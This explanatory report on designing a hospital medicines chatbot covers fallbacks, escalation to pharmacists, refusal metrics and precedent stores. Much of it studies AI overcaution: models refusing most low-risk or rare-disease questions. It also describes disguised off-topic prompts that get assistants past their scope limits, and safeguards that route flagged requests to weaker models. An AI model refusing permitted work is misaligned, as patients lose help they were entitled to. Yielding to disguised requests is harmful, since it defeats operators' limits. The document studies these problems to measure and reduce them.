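Giving the user a reason can also help. In one notice used with GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells users that the system flagged their chat for possible cybersecurity risk, suggests rephrasing if this seems wrong, and points them to a way to get authorisation. This is good advice for a programmer whose harmless request was flagged, but inviting people to rephrase is riskier on a medicines line.

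### Rosa: when the fallback doesn't appear

Rosa, a Norwegian chatbot about hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, gives only predefined answers, written by genetic counsellors and geneticists. If it can't match a question, it sends a fallback message such as "I am sorry, I don't understand".

A regional health service offered the Rosa chatbot to newly diagnosed cancer patients, who asked it 1,140 questions in six months (Siglen, Høberg Vetti and colleagues, 2025, *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot*). Rosa gave 152 fallbacks and 74 wrong answers. The wrong answers were 6.5% of all replies, or 7.5% of those that weren't fallbacks.

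Rosa's earlier users were healthy people at risk of hereditary cancer, 175 of whom received an invitation to test it, according to *Evaluation of the Rosa Chatbot Providing Genetic Information to Patients at Risk*. For that group, Siglen and colleagues give a fallback rate of 9.7%, an error rate of 1.8% and an accuracy of 88.7%. These figures add up only if the 1.8%, like the 7.5%, leaves out fallbacks. As shares of all questions, the results were:

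| | Healthy people at risk | Cancer patients |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| Wrong answer | About 1.6% | 6.5% |

The fallback rate rose by a factor of about 1.4, and the rate of wrong answers quadrupled. Together they rose by 8.5 percentage points, with wrong answers accounting for 4.9. Over half of the additional failures therefore reached patients as wrong answers, with no sign of an error.

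The cancer patients often asked about prognosis, treatment and surgery, although they had been told that Rosa covered only hereditary cancer. These questions share many words with the ones Rosa can answer, which is probably why it matched so many of them. The two groups used the chatbot years apart, so other changes may have contributed.

The hospital can't rely on a rise in fallbacks to show that a new group of patients has started using the medicines line, so pharmacists should also read a sample of the answers. They can store common questions that the service doesn't cover, with a referral as the approved decision. A question about prognosis would then match one of these precedents, and the service would refer the patient to her oncologist.

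### Why "I don't understand" is dangerous after a double dose

If the man who took his tablet twice receives the reply "I'm sorry, I don't understand," he may decide to wait and see, because the reply doesn't indicate that his question is urgent. He would have received the same reply if he had asked about a bicycle rack.

A user who gets no answer may look elsewhere. In the CataractBot pilot, people who received "I don't know" turned to Google, friends and family. That does little harm if the question is about yoga after surgery, but someone who has taken too much medicine may lose valuable time.

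Or he may try again in different words. His first message said that he had taken two tablets. His second might be shorter: "Problem with my ramipril this morning, what should I do now?" This leaves out the fact that made the request dangerous and sounds more like the missed-dose precedent. Each attempt is another chance of a false match. If the chance is 5% each time and the attempts are independent, three attempts give

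$$1-0.95^3\approx 14\%.$$

This is another reason to judge each message together with the earlier ones.

### A route for urgent requests

Urgent requests need a route that doesn't wait for a match. On the medicines line, the check for urgency, which is part of assigning the risk level, should run as soon as a message arrives. If it finds a possible overdose, the system does the following without waiting for the search:

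1. It shows the template with the emergency number within a second or two.
2. It alerts the duty pharmacist and passes on the patient's exact words.
3. It asks which medicine he took, how much and when, so that the pharmacist has the facts when she joins.
4. If she doesn't accept the request within two minutes, it alerts a second pharmacist.
5. If nobody has accepted after five minutes, it tells the patient so and repeats the emergency number.

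The last step is easy to forget. A patient who reads "A pharmacist will be with you shortly" may put off phoning for help, so if no pharmacist comes, the message can leave the patient worse off than no message would. The times are examples, and the hospital would have to set its own with its emergency staff.

The check will miss some urgent messages, for instance because of a misspelling. A permanent button labelled "I've taken too much medicine" would let patients reach the same route without the system having to interpret any text. Some patients will press it unnecessarily. Showing them the notice has almost no downside, but the call takes up a pharmacist's time.

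### Calling a person

A person can ask follow-up questions and notice things that no field covers, but may take hours to reply. CataractBot tries to avoid this delay by answering at once and having a person check the answer afterwards. Its first reply to a medical question carries a question mark to show that nobody has verified it. The patient's surgeon then receives the question and the reply, and either approves the reply or sends a correction. If the surgeon hasn't responded after three hours, the request also goes to a second doctor. After six hours, both get a reminder. Questions that the bot answered with "I don't know" follow the same route, so the patient may still get an answer later. Practical questions go to patient coordinators in the same way.

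In the study by Sachdeva and colleagues, the system escalated 52% of medical questions and 69% of practical ones. Verification took 160 minutes on average, and staff left 1% of the medical questions and 25% of the practical ones unverified. Most of the unverified practical questions came in the day before surgery, when many people asked about the schedule, some repeatedly.

Whether 160 minutes is acceptable depends on the question. One companion in the pilot pointed out that eye drops may be due every two hours, so an answer about them that takes longer is useless. On the medicines line, a question about storing tablets can wait three hours. A question about a missed dose needs an answer well before the next dose is due, and one about a double dose can't wait for CataractBot's first escalation.

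The hospital in Bangalore sent unverified answers because its staff expected that patients who had to wait would phone repeatedly or search online. But a patient with a high-risk question about medicines might act on a wrong answer long before the correction arrives, so the medicines line should send only the emergency template while the patient waits.

Staff also need to know what has already happened. One companion in the pilot asked whether the patient's surgery could wait until February. The chatbot couldn't answer, and the doctor's correction was "Please come and check". This frustrated the companion, because the patient had already had a full examination. Doctors who took over escalated questions knew even less about the patient. The medicines line should therefore give staff the whole conversation, the nearest precedent and the reason the system rejected it.

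Sending too many requests to staff delays the urgent ones. Suppose a pharmacist can handle $\mu=12$ requests an hour and $\lambda$ requests arrive. The standard formula for a single queue, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying handling times, gives an average wait of

$$W=\frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}\text{ hours}.$$

The wait is 5 minutes with six requests an hour, 15 minutes with nine, and 55 minutes with eleven. If the pharmacist took requests in order of arrival, a few extra questions about opening hours could keep the man with the double dose waiting for most of an hour. The pharmacist should therefore take high-risk requests first, and the system should rarely add low-risk ones to the queue.

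### Letting a model give general information only

A model can explain a subject without telling the patient what to do. Some people prefer this to no answer. One patient's companion asked CataractBot whether the patient would have local or general anaesthesia and got "I don't know". He would have liked to hear that 99% of the hospital's cataract operations use local anaesthesia.

OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers of this kind when a full answer could be dangerous. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on the user's apparent intention. A user could therefore get dangerous details by making the same request sound innocent. The new method judges the reply instead, and the model learns three kinds of response:

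- a full answer, if the request is harmless;
- a general answer without practical details, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden;
- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

During training, the model receives a reward $r=h\cdot s$, where $h$ is the helpfulness of the reply and $s$ is its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but seriously unsafe reply with $h=0.9$ and $s=0$ gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ gets 0.1, and a safe general answer with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ gets 0.6. This reward therefore encourages the model to offer whatever help is safe.

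Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In a controlled experiment with models that differed only in their safety training, the new method made replies safer when a request could serve both good and bad purposes. Safety stayed about the same on requests that were plainly harmless or malicious. They also report that the new method made models substantially more helpful and their remaining mistakes less severe.

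The formula is poorly suited to strict rules because it lets training trade some safety for helpfulness. A reply with $h=0.9$ and a minor violation, $s=0.8$, earns 0.72, more than the fully safe general answer, and a pharmacist might not accept that trade. The tests covered misuse and sensitive content, such as help with crimes or private data, but didn't measure how often a patient draws the wrong conclusion from a correct general statement.

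That is the main danger on the medicines line. If a patient asks whether to take her tablet before tomorrow's blood test, the store has no answer, and the model writes, "Most people take their usual medicines before a blood test," she will probably read it as a yes. The 99% in the companion's example would likewise mislead the one patient in a hundred who needs general anaesthesia. For medium-risk questions, the hospital could let the model quote only from approved leaflets and identify the decision left to the pharmacist. For low-risk questions, such as where to lock a bicycle, a general answer from the hospital's website is enough.

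### Passing the request to another model

Some developers now pass flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how this works for users of two of the company's models. If automatic checks flag a risky cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. Certain biology requests go to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of passing them to another model. Users see a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered, and they can turn automatic switching off.

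OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. Users who do legitimate security work can verify their identity to regain access to the stronger model.

The argument for switching to a weaker model is that the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. A weaker model gives an attacker less help, but a programmer whose harmless request triggered the alarm still gets an answer. False alarms, which both companies acknowledge happen, therefore do less harm. In Anthropic's apps, even a file or search result that the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

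One objection is that the user may not notice the weaker answer. When OpenAI published its page, only a test version of its command-line program told users about the switch, although the company planned to add the notice to its other products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches from Claude Fable 5 in a log separate from the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8. Evaluation software can spare testers this search. *Fallbacks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's evaluation tool, Inspect, records which model produced each answer.

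Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* warns that the user gets the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded. The guide also says that later messages in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but a harmless follow-up question may get a weaker answer than it would have in a new conversation.

The argument for a weaker model mostly fails for the medicines line. The patients who use it are rarely attackers, and the danger is a wrong answer. A weaker model is more likely to answer a question about a double dose incorrectly. The hospital should restrict what the second model may do rather than choose a weaker one. For instance, it could give a strong model access only to approved leaflets and let it draft replies to medium-risk questions for a pharmacist to check.

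### Refusing

A refusal is quick and takes no staff time, but the patient leaves without help and may look for it somewhere less reliable. Refusal suits requests that the service should never fulfil. If a man asks which medicines his neighbour takes, the system should decline, whatever the similarity score.

Even when the system refuses, it can explain why and suggest something else. *ALTSTEER*, a method from 2026, keeps the model's decision to refuse but aims to steer the wording towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This differs from a partial answer, because the model still withholds what the user asked for. The man could learn that the hospital protects every patient's records, and that his neighbour can name him as a contact.

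A high-risk request may call for both a refusal and help from a person. If someone asks how many tablets it would take to end a life, the system must not give a figure. It should immediately show emergency and crisis phone numbers and alert a member of staff, because the person asking may be in danger whether or not the question has a precedent.

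## Measuring false refusals and coverage

A refusal is easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether the patient should have got an answer. The hospital therefore has to sort requests twice: by whether the service could have answered them safely, and by what actually happened. For 1,000 requests, the (invented) result might be:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Useful fallback | Refusal | Total |
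|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 198 | 1 | 101 | 600 | 900 |
| Not answerable | 0 | 1 | 59 | 40 | 100 |

The second row contains requests for which any answer from the system would be wrong, such as the double dose or a question about a neighbour's medicines. A fallback is useful if it gets the patient some help, for example from a pharmacist who takes the call. A template reply that provides no help counts as a refusal, and so does a call that nobody answers.

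Several rates follow from the table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered requests | Correct answers / all answers | 198/200 = 99% |
| Coverage | All answers / all requests | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Wrong-answer rate | Wrong answers / all requests | 2/1,000 = 0.2% |
| False-refusal rate | Refusals of answerable requests / answerable requests | 600/900 = 67% |
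| Answerable requests served | Correct answers and useful fallbacks / answerable requests | 299/900 = 33% |
| Unanswerable requests answered | Answers to unanswerable requests / unanswerable requests | 1/100 = 1% |

The hospital could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even though the system refused two thirds of the requests it could have answered. The wrong-answer rate looks even better because its denominator includes unanswered requests.

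Real models show the same gap on a smaller scale. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the model answered 1,015 questions correctly, got 36 wrong and refused 222. Its accuracy was 96.6% on the questions it answered but 79.7% on the whole set. The refused questions weren't especially hard, since the counts imply that three other models all gave the right answer to at least 179 of them.

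### Finding the refusals that were false

The hospital can't calculate the false-refusal rate from its logs, because they contain the request, the best similarity score and the template sent, but not the answer the patient should have got. A false refusal therefore looks the same as a justified one. Patients are unlikely to report false refusals either, since someone who gets no answer can't know that the service had one. The number of fallbacks is also a poor guide. The chatbot Rosa's fallback rate rose modestly while its rate of wrong answers quadrupled.

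Pharmacists can estimate the false-refusal rate by reviewing random samples of requests. Suppose the medicines line refused 3,000 of last month's 10,000 requests. The pharmacists read a random 200 of these refusals and find that the service could have answered 50, or 25%. The 95% interval is about 19 to 31%, or 570 to 930 of the 3,000 refusals. To turn the estimate of 750 false refusals into a rate, they also need a sample of the other 7,000 requests, because the denominator is all answerable requests. If 6,250 of those were answerable, the false-refusal rate is 750/(750 + 6,250), or about 11%. The reviewers should judge each request before they see the system's response, because seeing a refusal could make a request seem harder than it was.

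Paraphrase tests take less of the pharmacists' time because the right answer to each question is already in the store. Staff reword each of the 400 stored questions five times, and any refusal counts as a false refusal. If the system refuses 300 of the 2,000 rewordings, the false refusal rate is 15%. The PayPal test was of this kind, and the system missed seven of 54 rewordings. But these tests cover only questions that the store already answers, and staff probably write more tidily than a worried patient typing on a phone.

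A third method uses harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the medicines line, examples could be "How do I get rid of leftover morphine patches?" and "Will this cream kill athlete's foot?" The instructions for generating such questions in *SSP-Bench* (2026) specify mostly short, casual questions of 8 to 15 words that don't explain why they are legitimate. This is sensible because patients rarely say they have a good reason for asking.

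The test in *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) included 238 harmless legal questions, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime. Before training on similar questions, one classifier flagged 35.7% of them as violations. Another, which compared separate embeddings of the question and the possible verdicts, flagged 90.3%. After training, the first flagged one question and the second none. The training also made both classifiers worse at general safety questions until Chen mixed other examples back in. An operator who removes false refusals in one area should therefore check the others again.

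Every test also has to define refusal the same way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals of harmless prompts, while *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions, counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. A paragraph advising the patient to see a doctor could be a refusal under the first definition but not the second.

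### The answers that abstaining throws away

The hospital can also replay refused requests with the threshold switched off and check the answers the system would have sent. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) made a similar comparison with eleven language models and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Each model listed the information it needed, rated its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average was at least 0.90. In the baseline, the same models reasoned step by step and had to answer every question.

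Letting models abstain reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions but lowered coverage to 87.6%. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. Models abstained on about 100 questions on average. The baseline had answered 68.7% of those correctly, and Şenol calls these correct answers "lost value".

The models abstained on harder questions, since the baseline's error rate on those questions was more than twice its overall rate. But for every wrong answer they avoided, they withheld about two correct ones. Under the cost rule, abstaining is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a fallback (1/0.313). Even the hospital's low-risk requests meet this condition, with a ratio of 10. The 68.7% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of useful answers, because a model that must choose from a list is sometimes right by luck.

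A replay detects a false refusal only if the system would have answered correctly had it not refused. If the right answer is missing from the store, or the search ranks the wrong precedent first, the replay produces a wrong answer and the refusal looks justified. The pharmacists' review can also catch those cases.

### Staying on topic without turning patients away

A system that answers everything has no false refusals, so a test also needs requests that the system should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), for example, supplements 141 prompts about biological research with a separate set of 15 that a well-aligned model should almost always refuse.

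Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how often assistants with a narrow job accept questions within that job and refuse questions outside it. They gave language models 21 such jobs, including booking medical appointments. Each assistant received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 general-knowledge questions outside it, which were asked first plainly and then disguised as part of the job. In one example, the booking assistant refused to convert a mixed number into a fraction, but did so when the user described the number as part of a compliance audit.

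The combined score is the harmonic mean of $A$, the share of in-domain questions the assistant accepts, and $R$, the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised outside questions:

$$S=\frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

Some of the results in English were:

| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Plain outside questions refused | Disguised outside questions refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
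| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the table shows a problem with any combined score. Mistral scores higher than Qwen-3 even though it refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Patients on a medicines line have little reason to disguise a maths problem, so the hospital would be better off with Qwen-3. The table also counts a question as "accepted" whenever the assistant answers it, so a wrong answer counts as a success.

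Lei and colleagues tried to improve refusals by following each question with a line telling the model to focus on its original instructions. With Llama-3.3 (70B), refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and acceptance of in-domain questions barely changed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, those refusals rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but acceptance of in-domain questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%, a loss that a developer measuring only refusals would have missed.

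### How much refusals differ between models

The choice of model can matter more than any threshold. *The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Flinders University in South Australia, tested ten models on 146 questions about local public services, such as court procedure and bushfire preparation. Of these, 37 were high risk, 53 medium and 56 low. The models should have refused only 16, none of them low risk.

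Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of all the questions, including 52 of the 56 low-risk ones (92.9%). GPT-5.4-mini refused 1%, but none of the 16 that it should have refused. The researchers then gave the models access to official sources through two kinds of search. Finally, they put each model inside a *harness*, fixed code that turns a question's risk level into instructions, limits the search to a register of government sources and makes the model fill in a form that states whether it refuses or calls for a person. The refusal rates were:

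| Condition | Lowest of the ten models | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1% | 97% | 96 points |
| With a basic search | 2% | 40% | 38 points |
| With a stronger search | 2% | 37% | 35 points |
| With the harness | 7% | 29% | 22 points |

With the harness, Opus 4.7 refused none of the low-risk questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on them fell from 53.6% to 8.9%. The search alone removed most of the difference between models, which suggests that the most cautious models often refused because they lacked local information, not because they considered the questions dangerous.

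The harness also used benchmark information that a real service wouldn't have. It received each question's true risk level, its search favoured the sources that the benchmark listed as correct, and it could instruct the model to refuse unsafe requests when refusal was the benchmark's expected response. No low-risk question triggered that last instruction, so it can't explain the fall in low-risk refusals. But the harness also instructed every model to prefer a limited answer to a refusal, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that instruction from that of the rest of the harness. Models with similar refusal rates can still refuse different questions. Among the 103 questions that triggered no instruction based on the benchmark's labels, the models' refusals overlapped slightly less with the harness than without it.

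Other results from 2026 show far fewer refusals. *HealMed* reports that GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of open-ended medical questions and Gemini-3-Flash none. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test with 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), Fable 5 refused three, and no other model refused any. The ten that Opus 5 refused were mostly questions about psychiatric medicines and requests from clinicians about patient care. A medicines line would receive many more of these medicine questions, so the hospital has to measure the refusal rate on its own requests.

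### Who gets fewer answers

Fable 5 is an example of how an acceptable average refusal rate can hide a group of cases that a model almost always refuses. Okonkwo and colleagues also tested it on RareBench, where a model reads a list of symptoms and names ten rare diseases that could explain them. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. A more neutral prompt recovered only 104 answers. The refusal rate was 99.7% in the largest group of cases, many of them severe metabolic diseases of childhood. It was 48.8% in the least affected group, where the cases Fable 5 answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the refusals add up to the total under the neutral one.) Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

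A precedent store can produce a similar gap even when no model refuses a request. Suppose 9,000 requests concern common medicines and 1,000 concern rare ones. If the store covers 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, overall coverage is still 73%. If the pharmacists then write new answers for the most frequent unanswered questions, most will again be about common medicines. Coverage will rise, but patients who need the rare medicines may not benefit.

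The way people write matters too. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six search methods on 112,165 doctors' replies to patients. They took 4,999 questions in mainstream American English and rewrote each three times with features of African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. They also compared 647 real questions classified as African American Language with 659 classified as mainstream English. A question scored 1 if the search ranked the original doctor's reply first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on.

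All six methods scored lower on questions in African American Language. The average gap was 0.023 to 0.051 for the rewritten questions and 0.034 to 0.091 for the real ones, although one of the six gaps for real questions could be due to chance. A gap of 0.05 would result if one question in ten dropped from first place to second. Neither comparison isolates the effect of dialect, because the automatic rewriting introduced some errors and the two groups of real questions also differed in subject, but both show a gap in the same direction. Translating the questions into mainstream English first didn't close the gap.

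The study measured rankings, not refusals, but a strict threshold on a precedent store could make the effect worse. If two patients ask the same question in different words, and their wordings score 0.91 and 0.89, only the first patient gets an answer at a threshold of 0.90.

Explicit refusals of medical questions are rare, but their rate varies by language. *HealMed* found that GPT-4o refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The gap between languages can be wider when a model is limited to a narrow task. In Lei and colleagues' test, Mistral accepted 73.1% of in-domain questions in English and 49.0% in Hindi, while Qwen-3 (235B) accepted at least 97% in both.

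Models can also refuse too little. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages with plenty of training data to 43.9% in languages with little. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that dialect also reduced the probability of refusal, in some cases to almost zero. However, in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), one small model refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% in standard English.

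Because of how she writes, the system may therefore fail to match a patient's ordinary question to a precedent and also fail to flag her message about a double dose. The hospital should run its paraphrase tests and reviews separately for each language and dialect that its patients commonly use, and count missed risks as well as false refusals.

### A separate table for each risk level

Low-risk requests dominate any total because there are so many of them. Suppose the medicines line handles 10,000 requests, with these results:

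| Risk level | Requests | Answerable | False refusals | False-refusal rate | Answers sent | Wrong answers | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 6,800 | 136 | 2% | 6,500 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 2,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| High | 500 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,900 | 456 | 5.1% | 8,025 | 30 | 0.4% |

One in five patients with an answerable high-risk question got no help, and one in 12 high-risk answers was wrong. The bottom row obscures this because its overall rates of false refusals and wrong answers are low. Even if the number of wrong high-risk answers doubled to four, the overall error rate would still round to 0.4%.

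The models in the Flinders study show the same problem. Without the harness, GPT-5.5 refused only 3.6% of the low-risk questions, but it also refused none of the 13 high-risk questions that it should have refused. Opus 4.7 erred the other way and refused too often. An operator could not tell from an average over both risk levels which of these errors a model makes.

Separate tables leave few cases in the row that matters most. With two wrong answers out of 25, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The hospital should therefore have its pharmacists review all 500 high-risk requests rather than a sample, and combine several months of results before drawing conclusions. The pharmacists should also check a sample of requests rated low or medium risk for high-risk ones the system missed.

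## Building the precedent store and keeping it correct

The hospital can raise coverage by writing new entries for the patients who get too few answers. But each new entry can be wrong, go out of date or match a request it doesn't fit, so the hospital needs rules for what an entry contains, who may add one and when to withdraw it.

### What an entry contains

The entry for a missed ramipril tablet could look like this (all details are invented):

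| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 117, version 3 | Shows later which text a patient received |
| Questions | "I forgot my ramipril this morning. Should I take it now?", "Missed today's ramipril, only just noticed, OK to have it late?" and 13 other wordings | Gives the search more than one wording to match |
| Deciding facts | Drug, doses missed, when the patient noticed, age, other medicines taken since | Lists what the field check has to extract |
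| Conditions | Ramipril of any strength, one dose, the same day, 18 or over, none | Limits the answer to patients it suits |
| Approved text | "Take the tablet now and your next one at the usual time tomorrow. Never take two at once." | The words the patient sees |
| Risk level | Medium | Sets the lowest threshold the entry may use |
| Approver | M. Osei, senior pharmacist, 2 October 2026 | Names the person responsible |
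| Source | Hospital guideline on missed doses, edition 4, section 2 | Links the entry to the guidance it depends on |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 | Stops the answer if nobody has checked it again |

Each condition also needs a rule for messages that don't mention it. If the patient's age is missing, the system should ask. Asking every patient about other medicines would lengthen every conversation, so the pharmacists might let that condition block the answer only if the patient mentions one. The system would then withhold the answer from the man who took his wife's tablet, but not from someone who did the same and didn't mention it.

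The entry needs its own risk level because the system can misjudge the request's risk. If the system always uses the higher of the two levels, a request wrongly rated as low risk still has to reach 0.90 to match this entry.

An entry that guides a model also needs the reason for the decision. If the entry records only that a patient's husband may collect a prescription, a pharmacist can't tell whether the family relationship mattered or only the patient's consent.

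*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard way to record approvals. When a person edits an AI system's draft, the record contains the exact change, the reason and a *hash*, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different hash. The records go into a log that software can add to but not rewrite. The medicines line could recompute the hash before it sends an answer, and withhold any text that differs from what Osei approved. A matching hash shows only that the text is the approved one, not that it is correct. CHAP comes from a company, Brightbeam AI, and is still a draft.

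### Gathering the first cases

Real questions are the best starting point. Before the pilot of CataractBot, an eye hospital's chatbot, a doctor and a patient coordinator wrote down 153 questions that people awaiting surgery and their companions asked in one week. Ramjee and colleagues ran these through the chatbot, and the doctor and coordinator judged the replies. The hospital then improved its documents and added new ones. The team went through this process three times.

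A week of questions shows what patients often ask, but it may not include the unusual facts that change an answer. Feng and colleagues deliberately looked for such facts in their case-repository project. They took seed questions from a Reddit legal-advice forum and showed them to legal experts. According to their poster, six workshops with 20 experts produced 28 dimensions, each a kind of fact that affects how an AI system should respond.

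A language model then receives a seed question, one dimension and the number of variations to write. For the question from the mobile-games company, one dimension was what its advertisers do with users' data. The model wrote one version in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company.

The pharmacists could vary the question about the missed tablet in the same way, with the patient noticing after two hours, that evening or the next morning. The approved answer fits the first two versions but not the third, so the condition has to be "the same day". With five deciding facts and three values for each, changing one fact at a time gives at most 15 variations, while combining them all gives 243. The shorter list is manageable, but it misses cases where the answer changes only when two facts occur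 together, such as a late discovery by someone who takes the medicine twice a day.

Feng and colleagues also propose asking members of the public to judge which responses are appropriate and to improve the generated cases, though they describe this step only as a plan. They note that a case makes a weak precedent if it lacks key details or if people have no firm view on it. On the medicines line, patients could judge whether they understand an answer, but pharmacists have to decide whether it is correct. If three pharmacists still disagree about a case after discussing it, the approved decision should be to call a pharmacist.

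In the workshops, an expert could accept a type of response if it was safe for the person who had asked the question to read. A precedent store needs a stricter test, because everyone whose message matches later will also receive the answer. Osei therefore has to approve the text for the whole group the conditions describe.

### How many kinds of question are still missing

The hospital can estimate how often patients will ask something entirely new. Suppose the pharmacists sort 1,000 past questions into kinds, where two questions are of the same kind if one approved answer would fit both. They find 140 kinds that occurred only once. The share of future questions that will be of a new kind is then about

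$$\frac{\text{kinds seen once}}{\text{all questions seen}}=\frac{140}{1{,}000}=14\%.$$

This is the Good–Turing estimate. It works because any of the 1,000 questions could have arrived last. That question would have been new if no other was of its kind, which is true of exactly 140 questions.

Even if the store held a perfect answer for every kind of request seen so far, about 14% of requests would still have no precedent. The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds are missing, so the 14% could come from 200 unusual kinds or 5,000 very rare ones.

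We can use the same reasoning to estimate the value of writing entries for the 140 kinds that have occurred only once. Suppose another 60 kinds occurred exactly twice, which accounts for 120 questions. If any of those 120 had arrived last, its kind would have been seen exactly once before, so about 12% of future questions will be of a kind that has occurred once so far. If an entry takes half an hour to write and check, the pharmacists would spend 70 hours to cover that 12%.

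The estimate assumes that future questions come from the same mix as past ones, so it will be too low when a new medicine comes into use. The hospital should also calculate it separately for each risk level. If 30 of 100 high-risk questions were the only ones of their kind, about 30% of future high-risk questions will be of a new kind, even if the store covers low-risk topics such as opening hours well.

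### Growing the store from staff corrections

A service can also add entries while it is running. In CataractBot, the patient's doctor corrected a wrong or incomplete reply in a few informal words, and GPT-4 combined the correction with the original reply. At 8 p.m. each day, a senior surgeon received a spreadsheet of the resulting questions and answers, marked which ones to keep and edited them if necessary. At 3 a.m., the system added the approved answers to a document that the model was instructed to prioritize over its other sources.

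In the pilot, most of the doctors' corrections supplied missing information, and only 11% fixed a factual mistake. The surgeon accepted 72 of 91 corrected answers (79%) and edited about half of those again, mostly to improve the tone or make them suit patients in general. The surgeon rejected answers that applied to only one patient, such as an arrival time for surgery.

The doctors who wrote the corrections never saw the combined text, which saved them a second check but left some unsure whether the chatbot had understood them. For the medicines line, a pharmacist should have to approve the final wording, since that is what patients will read.

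During the longer deployment that Sachdeva and colleagues studied, "I don't know" replies fell by 7.84%, and the accuracy and completeness of answers improved by 19.02%. Part of this may be because the questions changed over the 24 weeks. Corrections also filled only some of the gaps in the chatbot's information. In the pilot, the hospital still had to add documents on types of lens, lab tests and insurance.

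One doctor in the pilot estimated that the work took only 15 to 20 seconds per answer. But the doctors in the longer deployment often ignored questions about a particular patient, because those answers would not enter the knowledge base and reduce their future work. If the medicines line relies on the same motive, patients with unusual questions may wait longest.

Approving answers also makes people responsible for them. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and Chhokar, 2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India, whose supervisors supply answers when the chatbot has none. The supervisors learned from this work, but they worried about the extra workload and about being held accountable. Their concern about accountability has some basis, because the health workers treated the chatbot as an authority. A hospital should give its approvers paid time for the task and decide beforehand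 who is responsible for mistakes.

### Letting a model approve new wordings

Krites, the background judge by Singh and colleagues, links new wordings of requests to vetted answers without human review. In simulations with an ideal judge, the share of requests that received a vetted answer rose from 8.2% to 19.4% for chat prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for web searches.

The simulations also assumed many calls to the judge. Krites doesn't consult the judge when similarity is below a set limit, but the simulations set this limit to 0, so almost every request without a direct match counted as worth checking. These made up more than nine in ten of all requests. Singh and colleagues suggest raising the limit, using a smaller model or waiting until a question has come up twice.

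If the judge wrongly approves a wording, the mistake affects only later users who ask something similar. Singh and colleagues write that the added error rate is at most $\epsilon\,p$, where $\epsilon$ is the judge's rate of false approvals on the pairs it checks and $p$ is the share of requests served through approved wordings.

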